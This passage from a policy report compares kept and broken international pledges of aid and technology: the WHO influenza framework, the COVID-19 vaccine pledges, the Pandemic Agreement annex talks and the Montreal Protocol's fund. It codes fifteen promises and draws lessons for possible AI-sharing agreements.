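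The framework also asks for yearly payments from companies that use the network, whether or not there is a pandemic. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts the total at $28 million a year. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, payments are voluntary and depend on a company's sales of seasonal flu vaccine, but most manufacturers pay.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that WHO had collected more than $350 million by 2026. Contributions began in 2012, so the full amount, at $28 million a year, would have been $392 million by the end of 2025 or $420 million by the end of 2026. Companies have therefore paid between 80% and 90% of it, or slightly more.

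That is a far better record than the Cali Fund's, although both schemes ask private companies for money they could probably get away with not paying. Flu-vaccine makers probably pay partly because they need the network every year to track the viruses and supply the strains for seasonal vaccines. The sums are also modest, and each company knows what it owes. But the companies may not keep paying. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports some frustration among companies that feel WHO gives too little attention to their views on how to spend the money.

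WHO has used the contributions to support 86 countries. Three WHO staff members report in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) that 47 of the 48 countries that received help with drug regulation went on to license at least one COVID-19 vaccine. But they do not compare these countries with similar ones that got no help, and most countries licensed a COVID-19 vaccine anyway. The figure is therefore better evidence that WHO delivered the help than that the help led more countries to license a vaccine.

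The vaccine commitments have not been tested, because only an influenza pandemic would test them and the last was in 2009–10. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts under the framework, but only 17 are with makers of pandemic vaccine. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that these 17 companies would account for 87% of future production and have committed about 11% of the world total to WHO. In the best case, that would be about 940 million doses in the first year, enough for 470 million people at two doses each.

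A base rate should count the annual contributions as mostly kept and exclude the vaccine commitments because they are unresolved. The 17 signed contracts should not count as kept promises, because signing a contract creates a legal commitment to deliver but does not show that delivery happened.

Some of the doses might not arrive, because the contracts are subject to national export rules and a government could stop a shipment that the manufacturer was willing to send. In 2009 Australia told its vaccine maker to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. The United States also delayed its own promised donations until it had vaccinated more Americans at high risk. Rawlings and colleagues accept that similar behaviour would seriously undermine the framework.

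Under the framework, a company must sign an agreement when it receives a physical sample from the network, but the definition of covered material excludes genetic sequence data. A company that designs its vaccine from a published sequence may therefore owe WHO nothing. This gap matters more now than it did in 2011 because manufacturers can make mRNA vaccines without first growing the virus.

### The doses promised during COVID-19

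No such contracts existed for coronaviruses when COVID-19 appeared. In 2020, WHO, Gavi (a vaccine alliance) and CEPI (a foundation that funds vaccine development) set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries. Rich governments later promised to donate doses as well, through COVAX or directly.

| Promise or target | Deadline | Delivered by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| COVAX: 2 billion doses | End of 2021 | A little over 900 million |
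| United States: 80 million doses | End of June 2021 | About half at most |
| G7 countries: 870 million doses | June 2022 | 1.175 billion, by the G7's own count |

COVAX delivered less than half its target by its deadline at the end of 2021. It had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023. The United States missed its June 2021 deadline by only a few weeks, partly because recipients had not finished the legal and regulatory steps needed to accept the vaccines. By early August the country had sent more than 110 million doses.

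The G7 kept its promise in full, but the help came late for many people who needed it. Rawlings and colleagues report that a year after vaccines became available, rich countries had fully vaccinated 70% of their people and low-income countries only 4%. By mid-2022 the global shortage had become a surplus. In 2021 the United States raised its total pledge to about 1.1 billion doses, but by the spring of 2023 it had delivered fewer than 700 million, largely because demand had collapsed.

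The delays began with contracts that rich governments signed with manufacturers in 2020, before COVAX had raised enough money to compete. Some ordered several doses for every resident, and rich countries then received much of the early supply. Britain and Canada, which had paid into COVAX as buyers, also drew doses from it in 2021 despite having large orders of their own.

COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India halted most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. By June, COVAX was about 190 million doses behind schedule. The EU had introduced export controls in January 2021, and Italy used them in March to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. Manufacturing problems and late approvals reduced supply further.

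In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated vaccine doses, mainly because the doses were close to expiring. Other countries lacked the syringes, refrigeration or health workers to use large shipments that came at short notice. A count of doses delivered therefore overstates how many people the donations protected.

Governments understandably wanted to vaccinate their own elderly people first, but many went on to vaccinate healthy young adults while nurses in poorer countries waited. Rawlings and colleagues cite modelling which suggests equal sharing would have reduced infections in the first six months by about 26% in low-income countries and 15% in rich ones. If that is roughly right, rich governments held back doses even when sharing them would have served their own interests.

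For a forecaster, a pledge's deadline matters as much as its amount. Governments donated vaccines fairly reliably once they had more than they needed, but much less reliably during the shortage. Pledges of AI chips could likewise be less reliable if chips are scarce on the delivery date.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to settle these questions in advance in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's annual assembly adopted in May 2025. The United States did not take part in the vote, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, and it left WHO in January 2026.

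The strongest promise is in Article 12, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces with the rest of the treaty.

Each manufacturer that chooses to take part signs a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic, it must give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it makes them. It must donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of that 20% at affordable prices. The treaty's technology provisions are weaker. In the text in the "The World and Japan" Database, governments mostly agree to "promote" transfer "as mutually agreed" and to "encourage" patent holders to charge reasonable royalties.

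None of this is in force. Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and they cannot sign or ratify the treaty until the assembly adopts the annex. The treaty then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the assembly gave them another year. Another round of talks ended on 13 November without a finished annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says members still aim to complete it for May 2027.

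Two proposals are under discussion. Under the African countries' "federated" model, countries or regional centres would keep control of pathogen samples and raw data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases, many of them open, and give users several ways to access the material.

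Developing and industrialised countries disagree most about when a user's obligations should begin. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes a narrower dispute. Both models it discusses include binding contracts, and the EU and other industrialised countries object mainly to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest research, whoever the user is. They fear these contracts would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere.

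Developing countries answer that they shared samples quickly during COVID-19 and then waited for vaccines. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria's delegate warned at the November talks against "access by design and benefit by convenience". The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the demand for contracts up front a "transactional approach" that is unlikely to get good results. Given how the COVID-19 promises fared, it seems reasonable for developing countries to want the terms in writing before they hand over a virus.

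It is less clear whether those terms would give source countries enough leverage. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that they would not, because companies can often get the same pathogen or its sequence from another source. He proposes that governments enforce benefit sharing when a company seeks approval to sell its product. In November, Pakistan's delegate responded to the general argument about alternative sources, saying that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

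The Cali Fund's receipts support Love's argument about sequence data. Companies would find his alternative harder to avoid, since they cannot sell a vaccine without regulatory approval. But it would depend on the governments of the largest markets, mostly rich countries, imposing conditions on their own drug supply during a pandemic.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes calm talks in September and signs of convergence, but delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. Even if the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, ratification will take time. WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40 ratifications, took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029. If a pandemic began before then, most manufacturers of non-influenza vaccines would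 have no duty to WHO.

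## The ozone treaty, where most of the promised help arrived

The Pandemic Agreement still lacks the annex that would put its promises into effect. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, was also incomplete at first. It limited harmful chemicals but did not settle who would pay for poorer countries to comply. Governments settled that within three years, and most of the money they promised has arrived, though their record on technology is more mixed.

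The treaty's first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

### From "facilitate" to a working fund

The original treaty let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay each cut by ten years. Richer countries would make cuts first and pay to develop substitutes, which would probably be cheaper by the time others needed them.

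The treaty's promise of help was only a best-endeavour clause, with no amount or deadline. A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) paper quotes the clause, in which members "undertake to facilitate" access to safer technology, along with aid and credit to pay for it.

India and China stayed out of the treaty at first. Both expected many more households to buy refrigerators, and using CFCs in all of them could have cancelled much of what the richer countries achieved. The two countries wanted money before they would join. At a meeting in London in June 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

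The Fund works as follows:

1. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much money developing countries need to comply. The treaty's members then negotiate a budget, called a replenishment.
2. Each richer country owes a share of the new money. The shares follow the scale that the UN uses to divide its own costs, which depends mainly on national income.
3. A developing country plans its cuts, usually with a UN agency or the World Bank, and applies for a grant.
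4. An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven richer countries decides. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.
5. The Committee releases large grants in instalments, and a country must report on its progress before it gets the next one.

So neither group can outvote the other. In 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, listed India, Lesotho and Brazil among the members in one group and Japan, France and the United States among those in the other.

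The London meeting also rewrote Article 5, which covers developing countries. It now states that their compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and of technology transfer. The climate convention used similar words two years later, but the ozone treaty also set out a procedure. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

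The procedure doesn't cancel a recipient country's duties, since the other members decide what happens next. But it temporarily protects the country and forces providers to answer its complaint in public. No country appears to have used the procedure, perhaps because enough money arrived.

### How the Fund works out what to pay

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs". An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying with the treaty, compared with what a firm would have spent anyway:

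incremental cost = cost with the substitute − cost without it.

Suppose a locally owned refrigerator factory uses 100,000 kilograms a year of a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). HFCs replaced CFCs in many products, and the treaty now limits them too because they warm the climate. The factory switches to isobutane, which requires safer equipment because it is flammable. The costs below are invented, but the ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram is the real one for household refrigerators, from UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

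| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $1,300,000 |
| Less machines that the factory would have replaced anyway | −$300,000 |
| Extra running costs that the Fund accepts | $400,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$1,400,000** |
| Ceiling (100,000 kg × $13.76) | $1,376,000 |
| Left for the factory to pay | $24,000 |

This method calculates additionality separately for each factory. It depends on an honest account of what the factory would have spent without the treaty, which the owner has a reason to understate. The ceilings limit how much the owner can gain by doing so. The Fund also refuses to pay for converting HFC capacity installed after a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2020 for most developing countries, so firms can't profit from building a plant just to have the Fund convert it.

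### What governments paid and what the money did

According to the Multilateral Fund, its budget was $160 million for 1991–93, between $450 million and $573 million in each of the next ten three-year periods, and $965 million for 2024–26. By May 2025 the fund had received $5.06 billion, including interest. Dividing that income by the sum of the budgets would understate the share of promised money that donors paid, because a budget can include money left over from the previous period.

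Governments fell furthest behind on their payments in the early years. In late 1996 they still owed $151 million, or 22% of what they had agreed to pay for 1991–96, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*. More than half of this was for 1996, and the Fund expected to collect most of that. Governments also owed $65 million for 1991–95, about 12% of what they had agreed to pay for those years, and the Fund expected to collect only $1.4 million of it. Much of this older debt was owed by Russia and other formerly communist countries, whose economies had shrunk drastically. Since then, the Fund has generally collected more than 90% of agreed contributions, close to the rate for the IAEA's technical cooperation fund.

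The money also reached the projects. By July 2025 the Executive Committee had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects and activities, and the agencies had spent $3.80 billion by the end of 2023. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a more recent total of $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries.

UNEP reports that these projects were meant to eliminate 488,766 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each one does, and had eliminated 498,605 tonnes, or 102%. The surplus comes entirely from halons, which are used to fight fires. Without halons the figure is just under 98%, and some projects were still running. Both totals add production to consumption, so a tonne that one funded factory stopped making and another stopped using counts twice. Even so, few other pledges of international help have produced such good results or recorded them in such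 detail.

Some of the reported cuts did not last. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though China had accepted money from the Fund to close its CFC plants. China cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

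There may be similar trouble with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a temporary substitute for CFCs that does less damage to the ozone layer. The campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency accepts in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that developing countries are ahead of the required cuts. But it found that reported HCFC production had exceeded consumption every year since 2014, by a total of almost 20,000 weighted tonnes, which is more than 18 months of developing countries' current consumption. The surplus could be in storage or going to unreported uses.

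### The dispute over HFC-134a

At the London meeting, members promised technology as well as money. They had to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". As with TRIPS, private firms owned the technology, and the promise did not bind them.

The main test was HFC-134a, the leading replacement for the CFC used in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Indian chemical companies that had made CFCs wanted to make it themselves. *India catching up fast* (1993), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, lists DuPont, ICI, Hoechst and Showa Denka as the producers of HFC-134a and notes that they held patents abroad. *Indigenous effort bears fruit* (1993), from the same magazine, reports that the foreign companies preferred to sell developing countries the finished product.

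One supplier reportedly asked an Indian firm to pay $25 million for the technology, when the firm thought $2 million to $8 million would be fair. As alternatives, the supplier proposed a joint venture in which it would hold the majority or a limit on the Indian firm's exports, but the firm accepted neither. Korean firms also complained that foreign patents kept them from making substitutes.

The Fund did not solve the problem. Its list of eligible costs included patents and royalties from the start, but according to Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?*, the Fund would not pay the high prices that patent owners asked. The grace period did not help either. The article cites a World Bank study showing that the HFC-134a patents would expire only after 2010, the year by which developing countries had to stop using CFCs.

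Firms and governments found several ways around the patents:

- Both India and South Korea paid for research of their own. By September 1993 the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology in Hyderabad had developed a process for making HFC-134a, and its director hoped for commercial production by 1996.
- Many developing countries switched to HCFCs, which were cheaper. Down To Earth's *The gas game* blames the "prohibitive rates" for HFC-134a technology. These countries later had to convert again, at further cost to the Fund.
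- Some refrigerator makers chose hydrocarbons such as isobutane, which nobody could patent as a chemical.
- SRF, an Indian company, eventually made HFC-134a and in 2015 bought DuPont's business in the medical grade of the gas. Cooling Post's *DuPont sells 134a pharma business* reports that the purchase included the know-how to build a plant. By then more than 20 years had passed since the dispute began, and SRF got the know-how by paying for it, not through the treaty.

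The dispute may make the treaty as a whole look worse than it is. *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), by the Washington environmental institute IGSD, argues that patents have historically not stopped developing countries from expanding production, because many expired during the grace period. It adds that firms can buy licences or form joint ventures, and that the Japanese company Daikin offered some rights to another coolant, HFC-32, for free.

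The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate chemical producers from chemical users. A refrigerator factory needed a supply of HFC-134a, new equipment and training, and a grant could pay for all three. A chemical company that wanted to make HFC-134a needed permission from the technology's owners to compete with them, and often couldn't get it on acceptable terms. A forecaster should therefore record the money and equipment for users as mostly delivered, and the technology for producers as delivered late or not at all.

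The same argument arose again over the coolants meant to replace HFCs. DuPont and Honeywell patented the leading candidates, according to Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other*. Sethi's *Refrigerant gases, climate change and India* reports that India refused for a time to negotiate limits on HFCs, partly because the patented alternatives were expensive.

### HFCs and the 2026 replenishment

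In October 2016, governments nevertheless agreed to limit HFCs through the Kigali Amendment, which uses the same arrangement of delayed cuts and grants. Richer countries started cutting in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and a smaller group of mostly very hot countries have until 2028. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment and almost all had met their initial targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

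The help came more slowly. In 2016 governments asked the Executive Committee to write rules for HFC grants within two years, but it did not agree on them until December 2024, six years late and 11 months after the freeze began. By mid-2025 the Committee had approved projects to eliminate 12,180 tonnes of HFCs, but those projects had eliminated 895 tonnes, or 7%. Many of them were new, so this is a sign of delay more than of failure. The revised rules allow the Fund to pay for patents and royalties when "necessary and cost-effective", which could make a repeat of the HFC-134a dispute less likely.

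Governments agreed on the latest replenishment on 7 November 2026, again in Kigali. It provides $695 million for 2027–29, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The expert panel had estimated a need of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41% to 57% of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support "adequate", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of what countries will need.

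Late rules probably contributed to the smaller budget. The Fund had $594 million available in May 2025, and it is hard to persuade a finance ministry to send more to a fund with unallocated money. Donors may also be less committed than they were. When governments negotiated the record $965 million budget in 2023, some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding, according to Refindustry, a trade publication.

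Forecasters need to ask separately whether donors will pay and whether the money will be enough. Given their record, donors will probably pay most of the $360 million, but even the full amount is less than the panel thinks developing countries need.

### Why it worked, and what AI could share

The help was cheap for donors, since dozens of governments shared the cost of $4.5 billion in grants over 35 years, or about $130 million a year. Rich countries also expected large benefits at home, including fewer skin cancers. An AI fund for training officials and researchers could be about as affordable. The $3 billion that Guterres requested is less than the ozone total, though he wanted it much sooner. Large amounts of computing power would cost far more, and voters in donor countries would find the benefits harder to see.

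It also helped that few companies made the chemicals. Business Standard's *Ozone-Friendly Refrigerant Developed* reported that only five companies knew how to make HFC-134a. Governments could regulate so few producers fairly easily, but the lack of competition also let those producers charge Indian firms high prices. Advanced AI chips and frontier models also come from a small number of companies, so an AI agreement could have the same advantage and the same problem.

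The providers' commercial interests explain more of the pattern. DuPont and ICI were well placed to sell substitutes, and limits on CFCs created a market for them. Grants then gave poorer customers money to buy new equipment and chemicals, often from companies in donor countries. This fits the fact that users received help while would-be producers met resistance. AI companies also want customers in developing countries, so subsidised access to their models seems more likely to arrive than help in building competing ones.

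Trade sanctions explain why countries joined better than they explain why donors paid. The treaty banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a small country that imported its CFCs had little choice but to join. India and China could make their own, and they held out until the Fund existed. Chip export controls could put similar pressure on countries that import their chips, but not on a country with its own chip industry.

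Good design also deserves some of the credit. The 1990 Fund persuaded India and China to join after the 1987 promise to "facilitate" help had failed to. The Fund billed donors and gave recipients half the votes, and payment in instalments let both sides check progress before going further. But good design does not guarantee enough money, as the same Fund's 2026 replenishment shows.

An AI agreement could copy the committee and the instalments fairly easily. Incremental cost would be harder to copy, because no unit of AI risk is as easy to count as a kilogram of CFC. A fund could still pay for specific items, such as the extra staff a country needs to inspect its data centres. The help might also have to last longer, because a country that depends on a foreign company's AI model needs the company to keep providing access every year, whereas a factory that has switched to isobutane can keep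 making refrigerators without another grant.

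## Why some promises were kept and others were not

The ozone treaty had a budget, a formula for dividing the costs, and recipients with bargaining power, and its aid cost donors fairly little. Its success alone cannot show which of these features mattered. Comparing it with promises that had only some of them and turned out differently is more informative.

### Fifteen promises compared

The comparison has a row for each promise, not each treaty, because providers often kept one part of a deal and dropped another. It leaves out the Cali Fund, since nobody had promised the $1 billion a year that it failed to raise. These are the rules for the codes:

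| Column | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | "State" or "firms", depending on who held the promised technology, goods or money; "both" if each held a large part |
| Verb | "Strong" if the wording named a result to deliver; "weak" if it asked for effort, set a shared target or left payment voluntary |
| Amount and date | "Both" or "neither" |
| Outside count | "Yes" if someone other than the provider counted deliveries, or easily could; "part" if the count relied on providers' figures or covered only some deliveries; "no" if nobody could tell |
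| Who pays | "Shares" if each payer knew what it owed; "choice" if each payer decided; "buyer" if the recipient paid; "nobody" if the promise named no payer |
| Security conflict | "Yes" if the provider's government had a security reason to hold back |
| Leverage | "High" if recipients could withhold something the provider still wanted when the help was due |
| Capacity | "High", "mixed" or "low", depending on how many recipients could use the help as it arrived |
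| Outcome | "Full" if at least 90% arrived on time; "partial" if at least 25% arrived, but late or incompletely; "little" if less than 25% arrived; "unclear" if nobody can measure it |

A question mark means that a reasonable person could choose a different code.

| Promise | Owner | Verb | Amount and date | Outside count | Who pays | Security conflict | Leverage | Capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
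| Ozone: help for users of the chemicals | Firms | Strong? | Both | Yes | Shares | No | High | Mixed | Full? |
| Ozone: technology for producers | Firms | Weak | Neither | Part | Buyer? | No | Low? | High | Little? |
| IAEA cooperation fund, 2015–24 | State | Weak | Both | Yes | Shares | No? | Low | Mixed | Full |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | State | Strong? | Neither | Yes | Buyer | Yes | Low | Low | Little |
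| US fuel for Tarapur | State | Strong | Both | Yes | Buyer | Yes | High? | High | Partial |
| Oil for North Korea | Firms | Strong? | Both | Yes | Choice | Yes | High | High | Partial |
| Reactors for North Korea | Both | Strong? | Both | Yes | Shares | Yes | High | Low? | Little |
| TRIPS, Article 66.2 | Firms | Weak | Neither | No | Nobody | No | Low | Low | Unclear |
| Climate convention: technology | Firms | Weak | Neither | No | Choice | No | Low? | Mixed | Unclear |
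| Climate finance: $100 billion a year | Both | Weak | Both | Part | Choice | No | Low? | Mixed | Partial |
| Seabed-mining technology | Firms | Strong | Neither | Yes? | Buyer | No | Low | Low | Little? |
| Plant treaty fund: $116 million by 2014 | Both | Weak | Both | Yes | Choice | No | Low | Mixed | Little |
| Flu-vaccine makers' yearly payments | Firms | Weak? | Both | Yes | Shares | No | High | Mixed | Partial |
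| COVAX: 2 billion doses by end of 2021 | Firms | Weak | Both | Yes | Choice | No? | Low | Mixed | Partial |
| G7: 870 million doses by mid-2022 | State | Strong | Both | Part | Choice | No? | Low | Mixed | Full? |

Some of the doubts are about facts. The G7, for example, counted its own doses. Others are about definitions. Governments kept COVID-19 vaccines at home for public health, not defence, but the effect on other countries was much the same. The seabed rule counts as "little" even though the recipients agreed to cancel it. Leverage is the least reliable column, because it is hard to judge a country's bargaining strength without being influenced by how the deal ended.

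### Testing each cause

Whether a technology is privately or state owned seems to matter less than whether someone will pay the owner's price and whether the recipient would become a competitor. Chemical companies would not sell Indian producers the technology for HFC-134a on acceptable terms, and the countries whose firms could mine the seabed stayed out of the treaty. But private firms also owned much of the equipment that the ozone fund bought for factories. *The Future of Technology Transfer Under Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Shepherd 2007) describes a Beijing factory that stopped using a CFC in its air-conditioning compressors under an agreement with a British company. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, found few formal technology transfer agreements under the ozone treaty but still considered the fund a key factor in spreading technology. State ownership does not guarantee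 transfer either. Governments owned all the nuclear explosives they had promised to share the benefits of, but nobody received any.

A pledge's verb explains little about whether it was kept. The ozone and climate treaties both require "practicable" steps to transfer technology, and both make recipients' duties depend on what providers do. Shepherd attributes the ozone treaty's better record to its fund, its training and its short list of identifiable substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Climate technology, by contrast, ranges from power stations to crops. The British think tank ODI (2015) expected support under the climate treaty to stay small compared with ordinary investment in technology.

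Wording mattered in 1990, when a working fund replaced the ozone treaty's promise to "facilitate" help, which led India and China to join. But the strongest verb in the table, in the promise on seabed technology, helped keep the technology's owners from joining. Although contributions to the IAEA's fund are voluntary, members paid 95% of the target.

All three promises coded "full" had an amount and a date. This is partly because the code requires 90% delivery, which can't be measured without a specified amount. Seven of the ten promises with both an amount and a date still fell short. The plant treaty's members set a precise target, but no one was obliged to pay.

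An amount is more useful when it comes from a calculation that payers accept. For the ozone fund, a technical panel called TEAP starts with the cuts that each country must make, applies a cost per kilogram and deducts 15% from manufacturing costs for foreign-owned factories. The method still leaves room for argument. In May 2026, the panel put the cost of HFC cuts for 2027–29 at either $702–781 million or $970–1,053 million, depending on how it spread nine years of costs over three budgets (TEAP, 2026).

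Independent measurement let the ozone fund's committee withhold the next instalment from a project that had made no progress. The TRIPS reports had no such consequence. They improved after 2003, and Moon notes that in 2007 the United States tried to list only activities aimed at LDCs, but nothing in the reports shows that firms transferred more technology as a result. The plant treaty also had clear accounts, but they showed that its fund was mostly empty.

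*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests why reporting may not be enough. WTO members exchange trade concessions, so a member that loses out has a reason to bring a complaint and something to withhold. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange and rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints. Both situations occur under TRIPS. Countries with large drug and software industries have good reason to enforce its patent and copyright rules, but a poor country has little to withhold if it receives no technology.

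Pledges seem more likely to be kept when each payer has a fixed share. The ozone and IAEA funds have such shares, and both usually collect more than 90% of the money requested. The UN climate fund for loss and damage relies on voluntary contributions. By March 2026, governments had pledged $817 million to it and paid in $446 million, or 55%, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), though some of the rest may not be due yet. The exceptions are North Korea's reactors, which had designated payers but were never finished, and the G7's vaccine donations, which were delivered even though no formula set each country's share.

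Money in a fund doesn't help anyone until it is spent. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency criticised the ozone fund's committee for spending too little of its budget.

Security conflict is the most consistent factor, since providers fully kept none of the four promises coded "yes" for it. Even so, most of the oil promised to North Korea arrived, and the absence of a security conflict did not help the plant fund.

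Leverage helps explain why flu-vaccine makers, who need new virus strains every year, pay most of what WHO asks. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to the negotiations between developed and developing countries that produced its fund. But the developing countries' leverage did not extend to patents. According to an opinion article in The Hindu, India demanded compulsory technology transfer, which industrialised countries saw as "environmental blackmail", and the demand failed after China softened its position.

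North Korea had more leverage than almost any other recipient because it could restart its plutonium reactor. It restarted the reactor but never got the new ones it had been promised. IAEA members that need help have little to threaten donors with, but they still receive the money.

Recipients' capacity mattered for India's refrigerator makers, which at first lacked the skills and facilities to switch from CFCs. Between 1992 and 1997 the German, Swiss and Indian governments ran a project called Ecofrig, which took Indian scientists, officials and industry representatives to European factories and set up two pilot plants. Shepherd reports that most of India's seven major manufacturers then formed partnerships with European companies. Indian chemical producers started with more skill, which may have made foreign companies less willing to help them, since a capable recipient is a dangerous rival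 as well as a good customer.

The table leaves out cost, which may matter more than any factor it includes. The ozone and IAEA funds needed modest sums from each government, and the G7 gave away doses that it increasingly did not need. The plant fund was also cheap, but no one was billed for it. The combination of a low cost when the promise came due and a clear payer fits the outcomes better than any single column does. But this explanation was formed after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other cases.

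### Management or enforcement?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about why states fail to comply with treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply. Officials have little time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

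On this view, states seldom break a treaty deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or the economic and social changes the treaty requires take time. Four years after the ozone treaty, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the technical expertise to do so. The sensible response is clearer rules, technical help and patience.

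Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states can achieve high compliance by signing treaties that require little of them. In their analogy, a school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless because an orchestra that rehearses less makes no more mistakes than one that rehearses often. But the first orchestra may have chosen easier music.

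They call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. For a pledge of help, this is very close to additionality. Deep treaties tempt states to cheat, so they need stronger penalties. A promise holds only if

gain from breaking it ≤ yearly cost of punishment × (d + d² + … + dⁿ),

where n is the number of years that the punishment lasts and d shows how much the provider values next year's money compared with this year's. Downs and colleagues use 0.95 for d in their example.

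Suppose a provider would save $50 million by withholding promised AI chips, and recipients could retaliate in ways that cost it $20 million a year. Two years of retaliation would cost the provider about $37 million in today's money, too little to deter it, but three years would cost about $54 million, which is enough. If the provider would save $100 million, recipients would have to keep up the retaliation for six years. If it would save more than $380 million, even permanent retaliation would not deter it.

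If the management account is right, gaps between pledges and delivery should shrink as governments clarify the terms, train people and wait. Some of the record fits this account. Rich countries reached the $100 billion climate goal two years late, and COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses. But after three decades, better reports and annual workshops, there is no clear sign that Article 66.2 of TRIPS has produced additional technology transfer.

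Under the enforcement account, providers should keep promises that require little sacrifice even without penalties, but break those that require a lot unless recipients can hurt them. The IAEA's fund and the failure to deliver HFC-134a technology both fit this account. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* offers broader support: it reviews research on treaties, finds consistent benefits only in trade and finance, and suggests that enforcement could make other treaties more effective. But this is evidence about treaties' effects, which can differ from compliance. Chayes and Chayes give the example of whaling nations that obeyed their quotas, which were so high that the whale population crashed anyway.

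The deal with North Korea is harder for the enforcement account to explain. Both sides could punish a breach, but they disagreed about who had broken the deal first, and their retaliation ended it. Penalties work better when everyone can see the violation. From 1954 to 1978, limits on the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Later rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit enforcement, but the new rule was also much easier to check, a change that supporters of the management account would recommend.

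The ozone treaty also fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less well than they suggest. They call it shallow because most cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and they cite research finding that polluters were ready to make the cuts anyway. That may be true of rich countries' own emissions, but the fund's grants to poorer countries covered only incremental costs, so they were meant to be additional. The grants were deep in that sense but still cheap for donors, which suggests that the temptation to break a promise depends more on its cost than on its depth.

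This reasoning can also become circular, because anyone can explain a kept promise afterwards by calling it shallow. A forecaster who uses this theory therefore has to estimate how much the provider would give up by keeping the promise before the outcome is known. With that precaution, the enforcement account is probably the better guide to expensive technology that would create a competitor, and the management account is the better guide to delays in modest payments. Neither explains everything, and Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

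### Unable, unwilling or never obliged

Providers can fail to deliver because they are unable to or because they choose not to. They can also keep a promise without delivering anything, if its wording allows that.

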